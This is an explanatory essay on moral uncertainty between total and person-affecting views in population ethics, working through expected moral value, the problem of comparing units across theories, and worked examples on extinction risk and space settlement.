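# Moral uncertainty between total and person-affecting views: when one view decides choices about large populations

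## The two views, the uncertainty and a worked example

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, or how many people will. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice, as does a government deciding how much to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction. The study of moral uncertainty concerns what people should do when they are unsure which moral view is correct, even if they know all the relevant facts. The two subjects overlap because philosophers disagree about how much future people matter, and someone who has followed the disagreement carefully may well still be undecided when they have to act.

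Suppose someone is unsure whether every life counts or only some do. Many philosophers treat it as the default to weigh each view by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. When a choice affects trillions of lives, the stakes can be so large on the view that every life counts that this view decides the choice, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

### The total view and its critical-level relatives

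A population axiology ranks outcomes as better or worse, even when they contain different people or different numbers of people. An outcome here covers the whole of history, so its population is everyone who ever lives. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main candidates and stresses that such a ranking is only one part of morality. It does not settle whether people must always bring about the best outcome or may refuse to, for instance when doing so would violate someone's rights.

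Each person in an outcome has a lifetime well-being level, a number w that measures how well the life goes for the person who lives it. Zero marks the point at which a life becomes worth living. On the total view, the value of an outcome X is the sum of these numbers:

V(X) = the sum of w over everyone who ever lives in X

Suppose two people in a couple each have a lifetime wellbeing of 60. If they have a child, the child's wellbeing will be 40 and each parent's will fall to 58. Total wellbeing is 120 without the child and 156 with the child, so having the child makes the outcome better on the total view.

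The total view has some strong support. Adding up well-being is a familiar way to compare outcomes with the same population, and the total view extends it to cases where the population varies. Lives worth living also seem to be good things, and more of a good thing is usually better. But the view has a troubling implication for very large populations. Ten billion people at well-being level 100 have a total of one trillion, so the total view ranks a population of one trillion and one people at level 1 as better. In general, it implies that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms of the modern debate, called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Most philosophers still find it hard to accept, though a minority, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer,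 argue that the intuition against it results from bias.

Critical-level views keep the sum but subtract a constant α from every life:

V(X) = the sum of (w − α) over everyone who ever lives in X

Adding a person now improves the outcome only if that person's life is above α. The total view is the special case in which α is zero. If α is 30, the couple's child still improves the outcome (66 against 60), but if α is 50, the child makes it worse (6 against 20). A positive α avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as stated, since lives barely above zero reduce the total. But a vast population barely above α can still outrank any other, and Greaves points out that raising α to make this more acceptable creates another problem. If α is 30, adding one person with a life of suffering at −10 lowers the total by 40, whereas adding five people with decent lives at 20 lowers it by 50. The view therefore ranks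 adding the person who suffers above adding the other five, a result known as the Sadistic Conclusion.

### Person-affecting views

Many people reject the total view's basic premise, that the happiness a child would enjoy is a reason to have the child. Jan Narveson expressed their position in 1973 in a line that almost every discussion repeats: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Views that try to capture this position are called person-affecting. The two that matter here add up well-being as the total view does, but count fewer people.

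On presentism, only those who exist at the time of the choice count:

V(X) = the sum of w over everyone in X who exists now

On necessitarianism, only those who will exist whatever the agent chooses count:

V(X) = the sum of w over everyone who exists in all the available outcomes

Presentism and necessitarianism agree about the couple's choice. The possible child's well-being counts under neither view, and the parents' well-being falls from 120 to 116, so having the child makes the outcome slightly worse. The views differ over people who do not exist yet but certainly will. If the neighbours are going to have a baby next year whatever the couple does, that baby's well-being counts under necessitarianism but not under presentism.

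The standard objection to both is the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on the exact timing of conception, so after a few generations almost any large policy will have changed the identity of everyone alive. In Parfit's depletion case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells it, a community uses up its natural resources. People living over the next two centuries are slightly better off as a result, and those who come later have a much lower quality of life. Yet the later people have lives worth living and would never have been born under a policy of conservation, so depletion has made none of them worse off. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, then nothing has gone wrong, a conclusion very few people can believe.

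Parfit's response was that the change of identity should make no difference to the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes the most direct way to turn that response into a principle, which is to prefer whichever outcome contains the greatest quantity of what makes life worth living. This principle is the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A good part of the uncertainty arises because the non-identity problem counts against person-affecting views while the Repugnant Conclusion, the field's other best-known problem, counts against the total view.

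Each of the two person-affecting views has a further difficulty. Greaves compares two futures of equal size, one full of blissful lives and the other full of hellish ones. None of the people in either future exists yet, so presentism implies that the futures are equally good. Necessitarianism has a stranger implication: the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose one person is slightly better off in A than in B, and a second person is far better off in B than in A. If A and B are the only options, both people count and B is better. If there is also an option C in which the second person never exists, that person no longer counts, so A is better than B.

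It is unlikely that anyone will find a view with none of these defects. In a series of impossibility theorems, Parfit, Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that every population axiology must violate at least one requirement on each of various short lists. The requirements are compelling ones, such as avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) conclude that any honest inquirer has to be uncertain about population axiology, and they then ask how to decide in the meantime.

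### Credence and expected moral value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in the total view thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being true. The usual way of deciding with credences comes from the theory of choice under factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partially cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better.

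Greaves and Ord apply the same procedure to moral views. The expected moral value of an option, which other writers call its expected choiceworthiness, is the sum over the views of credence times value. With two views and a credence p in the total view, this is

EMV(option) = p × V(option on the total view) + (1 − p) × V(option on the person-affecting view)

and the best option is the one with the highest EMV. The attraction of the rule is that it takes account of how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely the view is. Imagine a credence of 0.6 that one act is better than another by 1 unit and a credence of 0.4 that it is worse by 10. Someone who simply followed the more probable view would choose that act. Its expected advantage, though, is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, and most people would think it reckless to ignore a 40% chance of doing something much worse for the sake of a small probable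 gain. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule at length, for cases in which it is possible to apply it.

Greaves and Ord confine their analysis to views that assign numerical values, so that one difference in value can be three times as large as another, and that rank every pair of outcomes. This excludes theories on which many outcomes are incomparable. Some philosophers reject the whole project of deciding under moral uncertainty, because they think that what people ought to do depends only on which moral principles are true, not on which ones they believe.

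### The problem of units

Even with well-behaved views, the formula for EMV adds numbers from different theories, and nothing so far guarantees that those numbers are on the same scale. Greaves and Ord use a case comparing the total view with the average view to show how much EMV's results depend on how the scales are matched. On the average view, the value of an outcome is the average well-being of everyone in it.

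| Population | Average well-being | Number of people | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| B | 25 | 16 | 400 |

On the average view A is better by 25, and on the total view B is better by 200. With a credence of one half in each, the expected advantage of B over A appears to be

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = −12.5 + 100 = 87.5

and so B wins. But the average view, taken by itself, fixes only two things: which outcomes are better than which, and how large one difference in value is compared with another. Multiplying all its numbers by a million leaves both untouched, just as changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit alters neither which of two days was hotter nor how one rise in temperature compares with another. After the multiplication A is worth 50 million on the average view and B is worth 25 million, and the sum becomes

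½ × (−25,000,000) + ½ × 200 = −12,499,900

and now A wins by a wide margin. In fact the answer flips as soon as the multiplier exceeds 8, since 8 × 25 = 200. The credences are the same throughout, and so is the content of both views. The only thing that has changed is the exchange rate between them, and the views do not contain one.

Philosophers call the difficulty of comparing value across moral theories the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Some sceptics think it has no solution, in which case expected moral value across the theories is undefined. Everyone else needs to specify how units of value on one view convert to units on the other.

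### Keep, Protect and Settle

An example with three options helps show the effect of different exchange rates. Under Keep, the present generation makes no sacrifice. Under Protect, it gives up a little to make human extinction slightly less likely. Under Settle, it gives up considerably more to found colonies on other planets. The figures for Protect and Settle come from Greaves and Ord, who treat them as two separate decisions, each against a baseline of doing nothing. The table combines them for illustration, which assumes that the same generation, of the same size, faces both.

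One unit is 0.1% of the present generation's lifetime well-being, so one whole generation's lifetime well-being is worth 1,000 units. Keep is the zero point on both views. This doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on differences between options.

For Protect, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, each living for a hundred years. That makes 10,000 future generations, or 70 trillion people. Extinction, in their model, means that no generation follows the present one. The present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being, which is 1 unit, and the probability of imminent extinction falls by 1 in 100,000. On the total view the expected gain is

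10,000 generations × 1/100,000 = 0.1 of a generation = 100 units

and after subtracting the cost, Protect is worth +99. On the person-affecting view only the cost remains, so it is worth −1.

For Settle, they suppose that humanity could colonise one in a million of the planets in the galaxy, or about 100,000 planets. Each colony lasts 200,000 years on average (2,000 generations), has a tenth of Earth's population and offers a quality of life half as good. So each colony is worth

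2,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 100 generations

and all of them together are worth 10 million generations, or 10¹⁰ units. The cost is a 10% reduction in quality of life for a hundred years. Since people in the model live for a hundred years, this comes to 10% of one generation's lifetime well-being, or 100 units. Set against 10¹⁰ it is invisible, but on the person-affecting view it is all there is.

| Option | What the present generation gives up | What it gains for the future | Total view | Person-affecting view |
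|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Protect | 0.1% of lifetime well-being | Extinction risk lower by 1 in 100,000 | +99 | −1 |
| Settle | 10% of well-being for 100 years | 100,000 colonies | about +10¹⁰ | −100 |

The last column holds for both presentism and necessitarianism. The colonists do not exist now and would not exist under Keep, so they do not count under either view. The same is true of the generations that would live only because Protect had averted an extinction. Greaves and Ord assume that settlement does not affect the people who will live on Earth after the colonies leave, so those people add nothing to the difference, whether or not they count.

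Greaves and Ord offer these figures as illustrations they find reasonable, not as measurements. They regard a million years as conservative, since a typical mammalian species lasts one to two million years and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Even a small chance of surviving for a billion years raises the expected figure. The +99 for Protect is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. It would fall to +49 if future lives were half as good as present ones. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, the gain would exactly cancel the loss, and Protect would be worth nothing even on the total view. Settle would remain valuable even if its estimate were much further off. With only ten colonies lasting a thousand years each, it would still be worth +4,900.

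The critical level, α, is the only assumption that can make the value of Settle negative. The colonists' lives are half as good as present lives, so if α is also half the present level, they add nothing and Settle is worth −100. If α is 60% of the present level, each colonist counts as a loss and the total falls to about −2 billion. The +10¹⁰ in the table is the value under the total view proper, where α is zero.

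For someone who divides their credence equally between the two views, Protect has an expected moral value of ½ × 99 − ½ × 1 = 49, and Settle has one of about five billion, so Settle ranks first, Protect second and Keep last. This ranking depends on the exchange rate assumed in the table, which makes a given improvement in the life of someone alive today worth the same on both views. The person-affecting view alone doesn't rule out a different rate. If its column is multiplied by 100, Protect comes to ½ × 99 − ½ × 100 = −0.5, slightly worse than making no sacrifice. Making Settle worse than no sacrifice would take a multiplier of about 100 million.

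## Comparing the views by what they agree on

The choice between Protect and Keep can depend on the exchange rate between the two views. The most natural way to set this rate, called content-based comparison, is to find cases where the views already agree and match their units there.

### Setting the units

The first step is to find a set of choices on which both views agree about every ratio of value differences. If the person-affecting view is presentism, choices that affect only people alive now form such a set, because both views add up the well-being of the same people. For example, if a choice determines only whether a living person has a lifetime well-being of 60, 70 or 90, then on both views the step from 70 to 90 is twice as large as the step from 60 to 70.

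The second step is to take one of these differences, such as one unit of well-being for a living person, and give it the same value on both views. Since the views agree about the ratios, all the other differences in the set then match too. The third step applies this unit to choices where the views disagree. The total view counts a unit of well-being for a future person the same as a unit for a living person, so fixing the value of a benefit to a living person also fixes the value of the colonies in Settle on that view.

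With the units fixed in this way, the formula for expected moral value becomes very simple. Write N for the change an option makes to the well-being of people alive now, and F for the change it makes to everyone else's. The option is worth N + F on the total view and N on presentism, so with a credence of p in the total view,

EMV = p × (N + F) + (1 − p) × N = N + p × F

Living people get full weight, and future people get a weight equal to the probability that they count at all. For Protect, N is −1 and F is 100, so a credence of one half gives −1 + 50 = 49, as before. For necessitarianism, N instead covers everyone who will exist whatever the agent chooses. That includes everyone alive now, so all three views agree that a benefit to a living person counts.

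MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, regard this comparison as intuitively obvious. They discuss it alongside another pair of theories, one that maximises human welfare and one that maximises the welfare of all sentient creatures. These two theories agree completely about what makes a human life go well and how much that matters, and differ only over whether the welfare of other sentient creatures matters too. It would be odd to think that human lives become less important if animals turn out to matter.

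### Why agreement about ratios is not enough

Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that people could compare two theories by finding a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both. This leaves open how anyone could know that the difference is the same. In 2009, Andrew Sepielli proposed a test that uses three options, A, B and C. Both theories must rank A above B and B above C, and the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C must be the same on both. Sepielli's proposal is to treat the gap between A and B as equal in size on the two theories, and to work out everything else from there.

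Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, shows that this test gives contradictory results when one theory is the total view and the other is the average view. Suppose three worlds contain one person each, at happiness levels 10, 4 and 2. On both views, the gap in value between the first and second worlds is three times the gap between the second and third, so the test gives each world the same value on both views. If each world instead contains two people at the same levels, the ratio is still three to one on both views, so the test applies again. But the average view values these worlds at 10, 4 and 2, while the total view values them at 20, 8 and 4. So if the units match for one-person worlds, they can't also match for two-person worlds. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

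The average view has a different common ground with the total view at each population size. In a world of n people, one extra unit of average happiness is n extra units of total happiness, so matching the views at that size makes one average-view unit worth n total-view units. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If x is the present average, the total rises by 6 billion × x and the average falls by x/2. The first row below is Hedden's calculation, and the other two rows repeat it with the units matched at the population before the policy (6 billion) and after it (24 billion).

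| Population at which the units match | Total-view units in one average-view unit | Credence in the average view above which the policy loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 99.99999999% |
| 6 billion | 6 billion | two-thirds |
| 24 billion | 24 billion | one-third |

Hedden finds the first result crazy. The other two are much less crazy, but they disagree with each other, and it is hard to see why the present population should set the exchange rate between two theories about all possible populations. MacAskill and colleagues are otherwise optimistic about comparing theories, but they also doubt that any population size would be a non-arbitrary choice.

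The total view and presentism don't have this problem. On both, an extra unit of well-being for a living person is worth one unit, however many other people there are. But Sepielli's test would still go wrong if ratios were all that mattered. Suppose one policy gives living people 1 unit and future people 10, and a second gives living people 3 units and future people 30. Compared with doing nothing, the policies are worth 1 and 3 on presentism and 11 and 33 on the total view. On both views, the difference between the two policies is twice the difference between the first policy and doing nothing, so the test would make one presentist unit worth 11 total-view units. If future people got 100 and 300 units instead, one presentist unit would be worth 101 total-view units.

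Something is clearly wrong with using these policies to set the units. The ratios agree only because the future benefits happen to be proportional to the present ones, and on presentism the future benefits are irrelevant. In choices that affect only living people, the two views count the same people for the same reason. This is why this pair has one natural common ground, whereas the average view has many.

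### Comparing theories that share reasons

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, develops this thought into a more modest proposal. He argues only that some moral theories have enough content in common to be compared, and he calls a group of such theories a comparability class.

His main example is Clara, who is certain that people should maximise the good and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is also good. If it is, she knows how much beauty is worth a unit of pleasure. Clara can count pleasure in full and multiply the value of beauty by her credence that beauty is good. This is the formula N + p × F, with pleasure in place of living people and beauty in place of future people. She takes the exchange rate from the theory on which both are good, because the other theory gives beauty no value.

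Tarsney adds that two theories can both value pleasure without valuing it to the same degree. Suppose Clara would accept the pleasure-only theory if there were moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and would accept the broader theory only if morality were a matter of what people happen to care about. The two theories would then explain differently why pleasure matters, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to give it the same weight. Similarly, in population ethics, someone might believe in the total view as a truth about the universe and see presentism as a convention among people who have to live together. That person would have much less reason to assume that the two views give equal weight to the things they both value.

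Comparing theories by the goods they share can fail when there are three or more theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone unsure whether the only goods are pleasure and knowledge, knowledge and beauty, or beauty and pleasure. On the first theory a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge, and on the second a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty, but on the third a unit of beauty is worth two of pleasure. Each pair of theories has a good in common, yet no set of units makes all three agree. Tarsney answers that the person is irrational unless they have some explanation of why one of these goods is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes people ought to have beliefs about how theories compare, which the sceptic denies. That is a fair complaint about Tarsney's account in general, but the total view, presentism and necessitarianism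 can't conflict in this way, because living people have value on all three and no two of them imply conflicting exchange rates between kinds of people.

### The sceptics

Several philosophers think that few or no comparisons of this kind are possible. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, considers cases in which the theory someone finds most plausible mildly supports an action that a less plausible theory strongly condemns. He denies that the strength of the support can be compared with the strength of the condemnation, using total utilitarianism and a person-affecting view as his example. He concludes that people should follow the theory they think most likely to be true. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the same rule in 2014 under the name My Favourite Theory. They also point out that two theories someone takes seriously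 might not agree even minimally.

James Hudson had offered a reason for scepticism in 1989. His agent has a credence of 0.6 that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. She can have 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realisation, or 9 of pleasure and 30 of self-realisation. The second option looks better because it gives up 1 unit of pleasure for 28 of self-realisation. But Hudson points out that the agent is certain one of the two is worthless. She is therefore certain that they have no common measure, so it makes no sense for her to ask whether those 28 units outweigh the 1 unit.

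This argument has much less force against comparing the total view with presentism. On both views, living people's well-being has value, and on the total view it is measured on the same scale as future people's. The agent is unsure only whether future people's well-being should be included in the sum. Tarsney thinks the exchange rate can guide a choice even if the theory that contains it is false, because the agent's credence in that theory is enough to make the rate relevant. He would say the same about Hudson's agent if she also had some credence in a theory on which both pleasure and self-realisation are good.

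John Broome holds that comparisons between theories are almost always impossible, and gives the total and average views as an example. His argument is fairly persuasive for that pair, but it doesn't carry over to a pair with a single natural common ground. Hedden's more general objection does apply to such a pair. If a theory is only a ranking of outcomes and gambles, its unit is arbitrary, and no fact about the theory could make a benefit to a living person worth the same on the total view as on presentism. Saying that the units match because the views agree about living people would then just be choosing a convenient convention.

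MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument proves too much. It would rule out comparing humans-only utilitarianism with the version that includes animals. It would also make it meaningless to say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous, yet people seem to understand such ordinary remarks perfectly well. So either a moral theory consists of more than a ranking, or much moral talk is confused. MacAskill and colleagues think the first is more likely, though a determined sceptic could accept the second.

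Tarsney adds that being unable to compare some theories doesn't show that we can't compare others. Even people who are certain of their moral theory can find it impossible to weigh a duty to their country against a duty to a sick relative, but nobody infers from this that investors shouldn't weigh risks against returns. He suggests that someone who is unsure about theories as different as utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing may have to guess which family of theories is right, but can still weigh their uncertainties within each family.

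Hedden's calculation for the average view suggests a different kind of objection. If matching the units allows one view to win almost every time, perhaps the units don't match after all. MacAskill and colleagues compare this with the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion, before the first atomic test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until the calculations were done, that possibility would have outweighed everything else in deciding whether to go ahead, but it would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed. The comparison seems right about the units. Someone who dislikes the result can still object to maximising expected value, but that is a separate question from how much is at stake on each view.

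### Could living people matter more on a person-affecting view?

So far we have assumed that a living person matters exactly as much on presentism as on the total view. But a person-affecting view could give existing people more weight than the total view does.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar possibility in another part of ethics. Sophie thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that her relationships with her family and friends give their welfare some extra value. Later she comes to believe that everyone matters equally. She may have decided that relationships add no value, so her family matter less than she had thought, or that she should regard everyone as family, so strangers matter more. The two resulting theories rank her options in the same order, with the same ratios between their values. But more is at stake on the second theory, because it gives everyone's welfare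 the value she used to reserve for that of people close to her. MacAskill and colleagues call the second theory an amplified version of the first.

Someone could also move from the total view to presentism in more than one way. They might take future people out of the sum, which leaves living people as important as they were. Or they might come to think that morality is fundamentally about the claims people have on one another, and that only people who exist can have claims. A person's claim might then be a reason to help them, in addition to the well-being that helping would produce. If so, living people would matter more than they do on the total view.

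The difference comes down to a single number, the exchange rate k, which is how many total-view units one person-affecting unit is worth. The amplified version of presentism is

V(X) = k × the sum of w over everyone in X who exists now

and the expected moral value of an option becomes

EMV = p × (N + F) + (1 − p) × k × N

When k is 1, this is the earlier formula. As k increases, justifying a sacrifice by the present generation requires more credence in the total view. With equal credence in the two views, Protect beats Keep as long as k is below 99.

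The value of k will often be hard to state precisely, but the choice may not depend on the exact number. Tarsney discusses Simone, who is undecided between utilitarianism and a theory that gives the interests of badly off people twice the weight of everyone else's. She can't tell whether that theory raises the weight of the badly off, lowers the weight of the others, or does some of each. So a benefit to a badly off person could be worth anywhere from one to two times as much under that theory as under utilitarianism. Many of her choices will be the same anywhere in that range. Likewise, a presentist who can say only that k is between 1 and 10 can compare Protect with Keep at equal credence without a more exact value.

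### What makes an exchange rate correct

Hedden's objection about units applies again here. If a theory is just a ranking with ratios, multiplying all its values by k doesn't produce a new theory, so the presentist has nothing to be uncertain about. MacAskill and colleagues answer with an analogy from the metaphysics of mass. If every object had twice its actual mass and nothing else changed, all the relations of heavier and lighter would be the same. Some philosophers hold that mass consists only of these relations, so they can't make sense of a difference between that world and ours. Others hold that each object has a mass in its own right, which makes the two worlds clearly distinct.

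MacAskill and colleagues take the second position about value. On their universal-scale account, the strength of the reasons for an option is a real quantity, measured on the same scale whichever theory is true. The reasons to help a living person could therefore be twice as strong if an amplified presentism is true as they would be if the total view is true. The account requires a fairly robust belief in moral facts and properties. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they think moral uncertainty already presupposes moral facts. They also concede that someone who gives some credence to the rival position about value may be left with theories they can't compare.

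A universal scale makes k meaningful but doesn't provide a way to measure it. MacAskill and colleagues treat amplifications of a theory as rival theories, and recommend dividing credence among them by the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They think most people will find some versions absurd, for instance one on which a year of healthy life is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism.

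However, even absurd versions can make a difference if people give them any credence and then maximise expected value. Because the formula is linear in k, we can replace k with its average over the versions of presentism, weighted by credence. Suppose someone who is evenly divided between presentism and the total view gives 99% of their presentist credence to k = 1 and the remaining 1% to k = 10,000. The average is about 101, so Protect now loses to Keep because of a version of presentism they hardly believe. They might also give some credence to amplified versions of the total view, which would pull in the other direction. Without some constraint on which versions deserve credence, the verdict could go either way.

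Others have tried to explain exchange rates without a universal scale. Ross, who also appeals to shared differences, suggested that a claim about how theories compare is really a claim about what it would be rational to choose. Saying that k is 1 then means, among other things, that Protect is a better choice than Keep for anyone whose credence in the total view is above 1%. Hedden objects that this is circular if we were comparing the theories to find out what to choose, and he reports having few intuitions about what uncertain people should do. MacAskill and colleagues think it gets the explanation backwards. Suppose Kate has a 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to give much of her money to relieve extreme poverty. On their account, people who judge that she should donate do so because they can already see how much more is at stake on Singer's view.

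Stefan Riedener's constructivism also ties comparisons between theories to choice. On his account, these comparisons result from ideal deliberation by the uncertain agent, guided by certain epistemic norms, about what to do in light of the uncertainty. They therefore depend on the agent and don't require a special quantity that options have in themselves. The account at least partly answers Hedden, because the agent can rely on norms for revising beliefs as well as on intuitions about what uncertain people should do.

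One candidate for such a norm is conservatism, the principle that people should change their beliefs no more than they have to. MacAskill and colleagues also appeal to it when they ask which theory Sophie should come to believe. Applied to the total view and presentism, it supports an exchange rate of 1 for most people. Someone who has always cared about the people around them, and doubts only whether future people count too, has no reason to change their mind about how much a living person matters when they consider that presentism might be true. Someone who finds presentism plausible because of the claims that existing people have may reasonably settle on a higher number. But it would be surprising if those claims made a living person 99 times as important as the total view implies, which is the factor needed to reverse the verdict on Protect when the two views have equal credence.

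## When the total view dominates

Another way to test the verdict on Protect is to keep the exchange rate at 1 and see how far credence in the total view can fall before the present generation should make no sacrifice.

### The threshold credence

Let s be what a sacrifice costs people alive now, and B its expected benefit to future people. In the formula N + p × F, N is then −s and F is B, so the sacrifice has a higher expected moral value than doing nothing when

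p × B > s, or equivalently p > s/B

The threshold credence is s/B, which is 1/100 (1%) for Protect and 100/10¹⁰ (1 in 100 million) for Settle. Someone who is 98% sure that future people don't count should still choose Protect over Keep, and someone who gives the total view a one-in-a-million chance of being true should choose Settle over both. In cases like these the total view dominates, which Greaves and Ord call overpowering. It decides the choice because so much is at stake if it is true, even though the person choosing thinks it is very probably false.

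The condition changes if one person-affecting unit is worth k total-view units. The sacrifice then gains B − s on the total view and loses k × s on the person-affecting view, so it wins when p × (B − s) is greater than (1 − p) × k × s. Rearranging gives a condition on the odds of the total view, meaning its credence divided by the credence in its rival:

p/(1 − p) > k × s/(B − s)

This assumes that B is larger than s. If it isn't, the total view doesn't favour the sacrifice either, and no credence can justify it.

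For Protect at k = 1, the odds must be better than 1 to 99, the same 1% threshold as before. At k = 10 the threshold is about 9%, and at k = 1,000 it is about 91%. A presentist who thinks living people matter a thousand times as much as the total view implies can therefore reject Protect unless they have almost given up presentism. The same exchange rate raises the threshold for Settle only to about 1 in 100,000.

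The threshold also depends on how many people will live in the future and how much the sacrifice lowers the risk of extinction. In the table, these two figures vary, while the sacrifice Protect requires stays at 1 unit and the exchange rate stays at 1.

| Expected future | Future people | Threshold if risk falls by 1 in 10,000 | By 1 in 100,000 | By 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 700 billion | 10% | never | never |
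| 1 million years | 70 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 70 quadrillion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

"Never" marks the cases in which the total view doesn't favour the sacrifice. Only the product of the number of people and the reduction in risk matters, so a reduction ten times smaller counts the same if there are ten times as many people.

The number of future people is much the less certain of the two. The forum essay *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* notes that estimates of the expected population that an existential catastrophe would prevent span tens of orders of magnitude. It suggests that some of the disagreement arises because people report their best guess when they should average over all the models they take seriously. Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity will last another million years and gives the remaining 1% to a billion years. Their best guess is 10,000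 future generations, but the expected number is about 110,000, which lowers the threshold for Protect from 1% to about 0.09%. An unlikely model of the future can determine B, much as an unlikely moral view can determine the choice.

### Why the ratio of stakes keeps growing

Greaves and Ord also prove a result that doesn't depend on particular estimates. They consider someone who divides their credence among the total view, the average view, presentism, necessitarianism and two "variable value" views, on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows. They take three choices and increase the number of people involved while keeping everything else the same. In each case, the option that the total view favours eventually has the higher expected moral value, for any credence in the total view above zero and any fixed exchange rate.

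The first choice is whether to add one person whose life is worth living but below average, without affecting anyone else. Suppose average well-being is 60 and the extra person would have 40. On the total view, adding them is always an improvement of 40. On the average view, it makes things worse, but by less the more people there already are. If there are 9, the average falls by 2. If there are 999, it falls by 0.02, and if there are ten billion, by about 0.000000002. The total view's stake is thus 20 times the average view's in the first case, 2,000 times in the second and 20 billion times in the third. On the variable value views, adding the person to a huge population also makes almost no difference, because it hardly changes the population's average or size.

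On presentism and necessitarianism, the two options are equally good, since the extra person doesn't count and nobody else is affected. A view on which two options are equally good doesn't affect the choice between them, however probable it is. Greaves and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 0.999 in a view on which all options are equally good, who splits the other 0.001 evenly between two conflicting views. This person should choose as if those two views had a credence of one half each.

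Weighing the total view against the average view favours adding people with below-average welfare when the population is large and opposes it when the population is small. Suppose someone has equal credence in the two views, and one average-view unit is worth 1,000 total-view units. Adding the person at 40 then has a negative expected value if it brings the population to fewer than 500, and a positive one if it brings it to more. Many people instead feel that adding such a person is good when few people exist and bad when many do, and Thomas Hurka and others developed variable value views largely to capture this intuition.

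The second choice is Protect in reverse. The Risky option makes present people slightly better off but raises the chance that no generation will follow them, while Safe leaves everything as it is. As the potential future population grows, the total view favours Safe by an ever larger amount. Presentism and necessitarianism favour Risky, but only by the amount present people gain. The average and variable value views may favour either option, but they can never favour Risky by more than a fixed amount, however large the future population. The third choice, settling other planets, works in the same way as the number of colonies increases.

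In all three choices, then, the ratio of the total view's stake to its rival's grows without bound. Call this ratio R. With one rival, the condition for the total view's option to win is

p/(1 − p) > k/R

For Protect and Settle, R is (B − s)/s, so this is the earlier condition in another form. For any odds on the left and any value of k, a large enough population makes k/R smaller than the odds.

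However, for any population size, some credences in the total view are too low for it to decide the choice. Someone who gives the total view one chance in a billion should reject Settle with its 100,000 colonised planets, and would need more than a million planets before accepting it. Greaves and Ord do show that once the option favoured by the total view has the higher expected moral value, it stays ahead as the population grows, and its margin keeps increasing. The total view can therefore dominate even choices that only slightly change the chance of a large future population. If Settle had just a one-in-a-thousand chance of founding its colonies, at the same cost, its threshold credence would be about 1 in 100,000.

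The result also requires an exchange rate that doesn't vary with population size. Suppose someone matches the total and average views at whatever population exists before the choice, so that one average-view unit is worth n total-view units when there are n people. Adding the person at 40 is then a loss of about 20 total-view units on the average view, however large n is. The gain on the total view is only twice as large, so the total view decides the choice only if its credence is more than one third. Methods that rescale the views for each choice can also violate this condition. Greaves and Ord say that for realistic populations, as opposed to the limit, "all bets are off" on statistical methods of scaling.

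### Theories outside the result

Greaves and Ord set aside theories that assign no numbers or leave some outcomes incomparable. They also exclude theories on which "better than" can be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Finally, they exclude actualist theories, on which an outcome's value depends on which outcome actually happens. They think actualist theories would complicate the analysis without changing its main result. The other exclusions matter more, because anyone who takes population ethics seriously should probably have some credence in those theories, and Greaves and Ord admit that they have very little idea how to include them.

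The forum essay *Getting on a different train* argues that the only good way to stop utility, meaning how well off people are, from outweighing everything else is to accept that some values can't be compared. Past a certain point, there would then be no answer to which option is better. The essay draws on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen about moral theories that can rank any two options and give some weight to utility. If utility keeps being added to an option that is worse in every other respect, either it eventually outweighs everything else, or each extra unit has to matter less and less, with its value shrinking quickly towards zero. The essay applies this to moral uncertainty as well, since a rule for combining theories also has to rank options.

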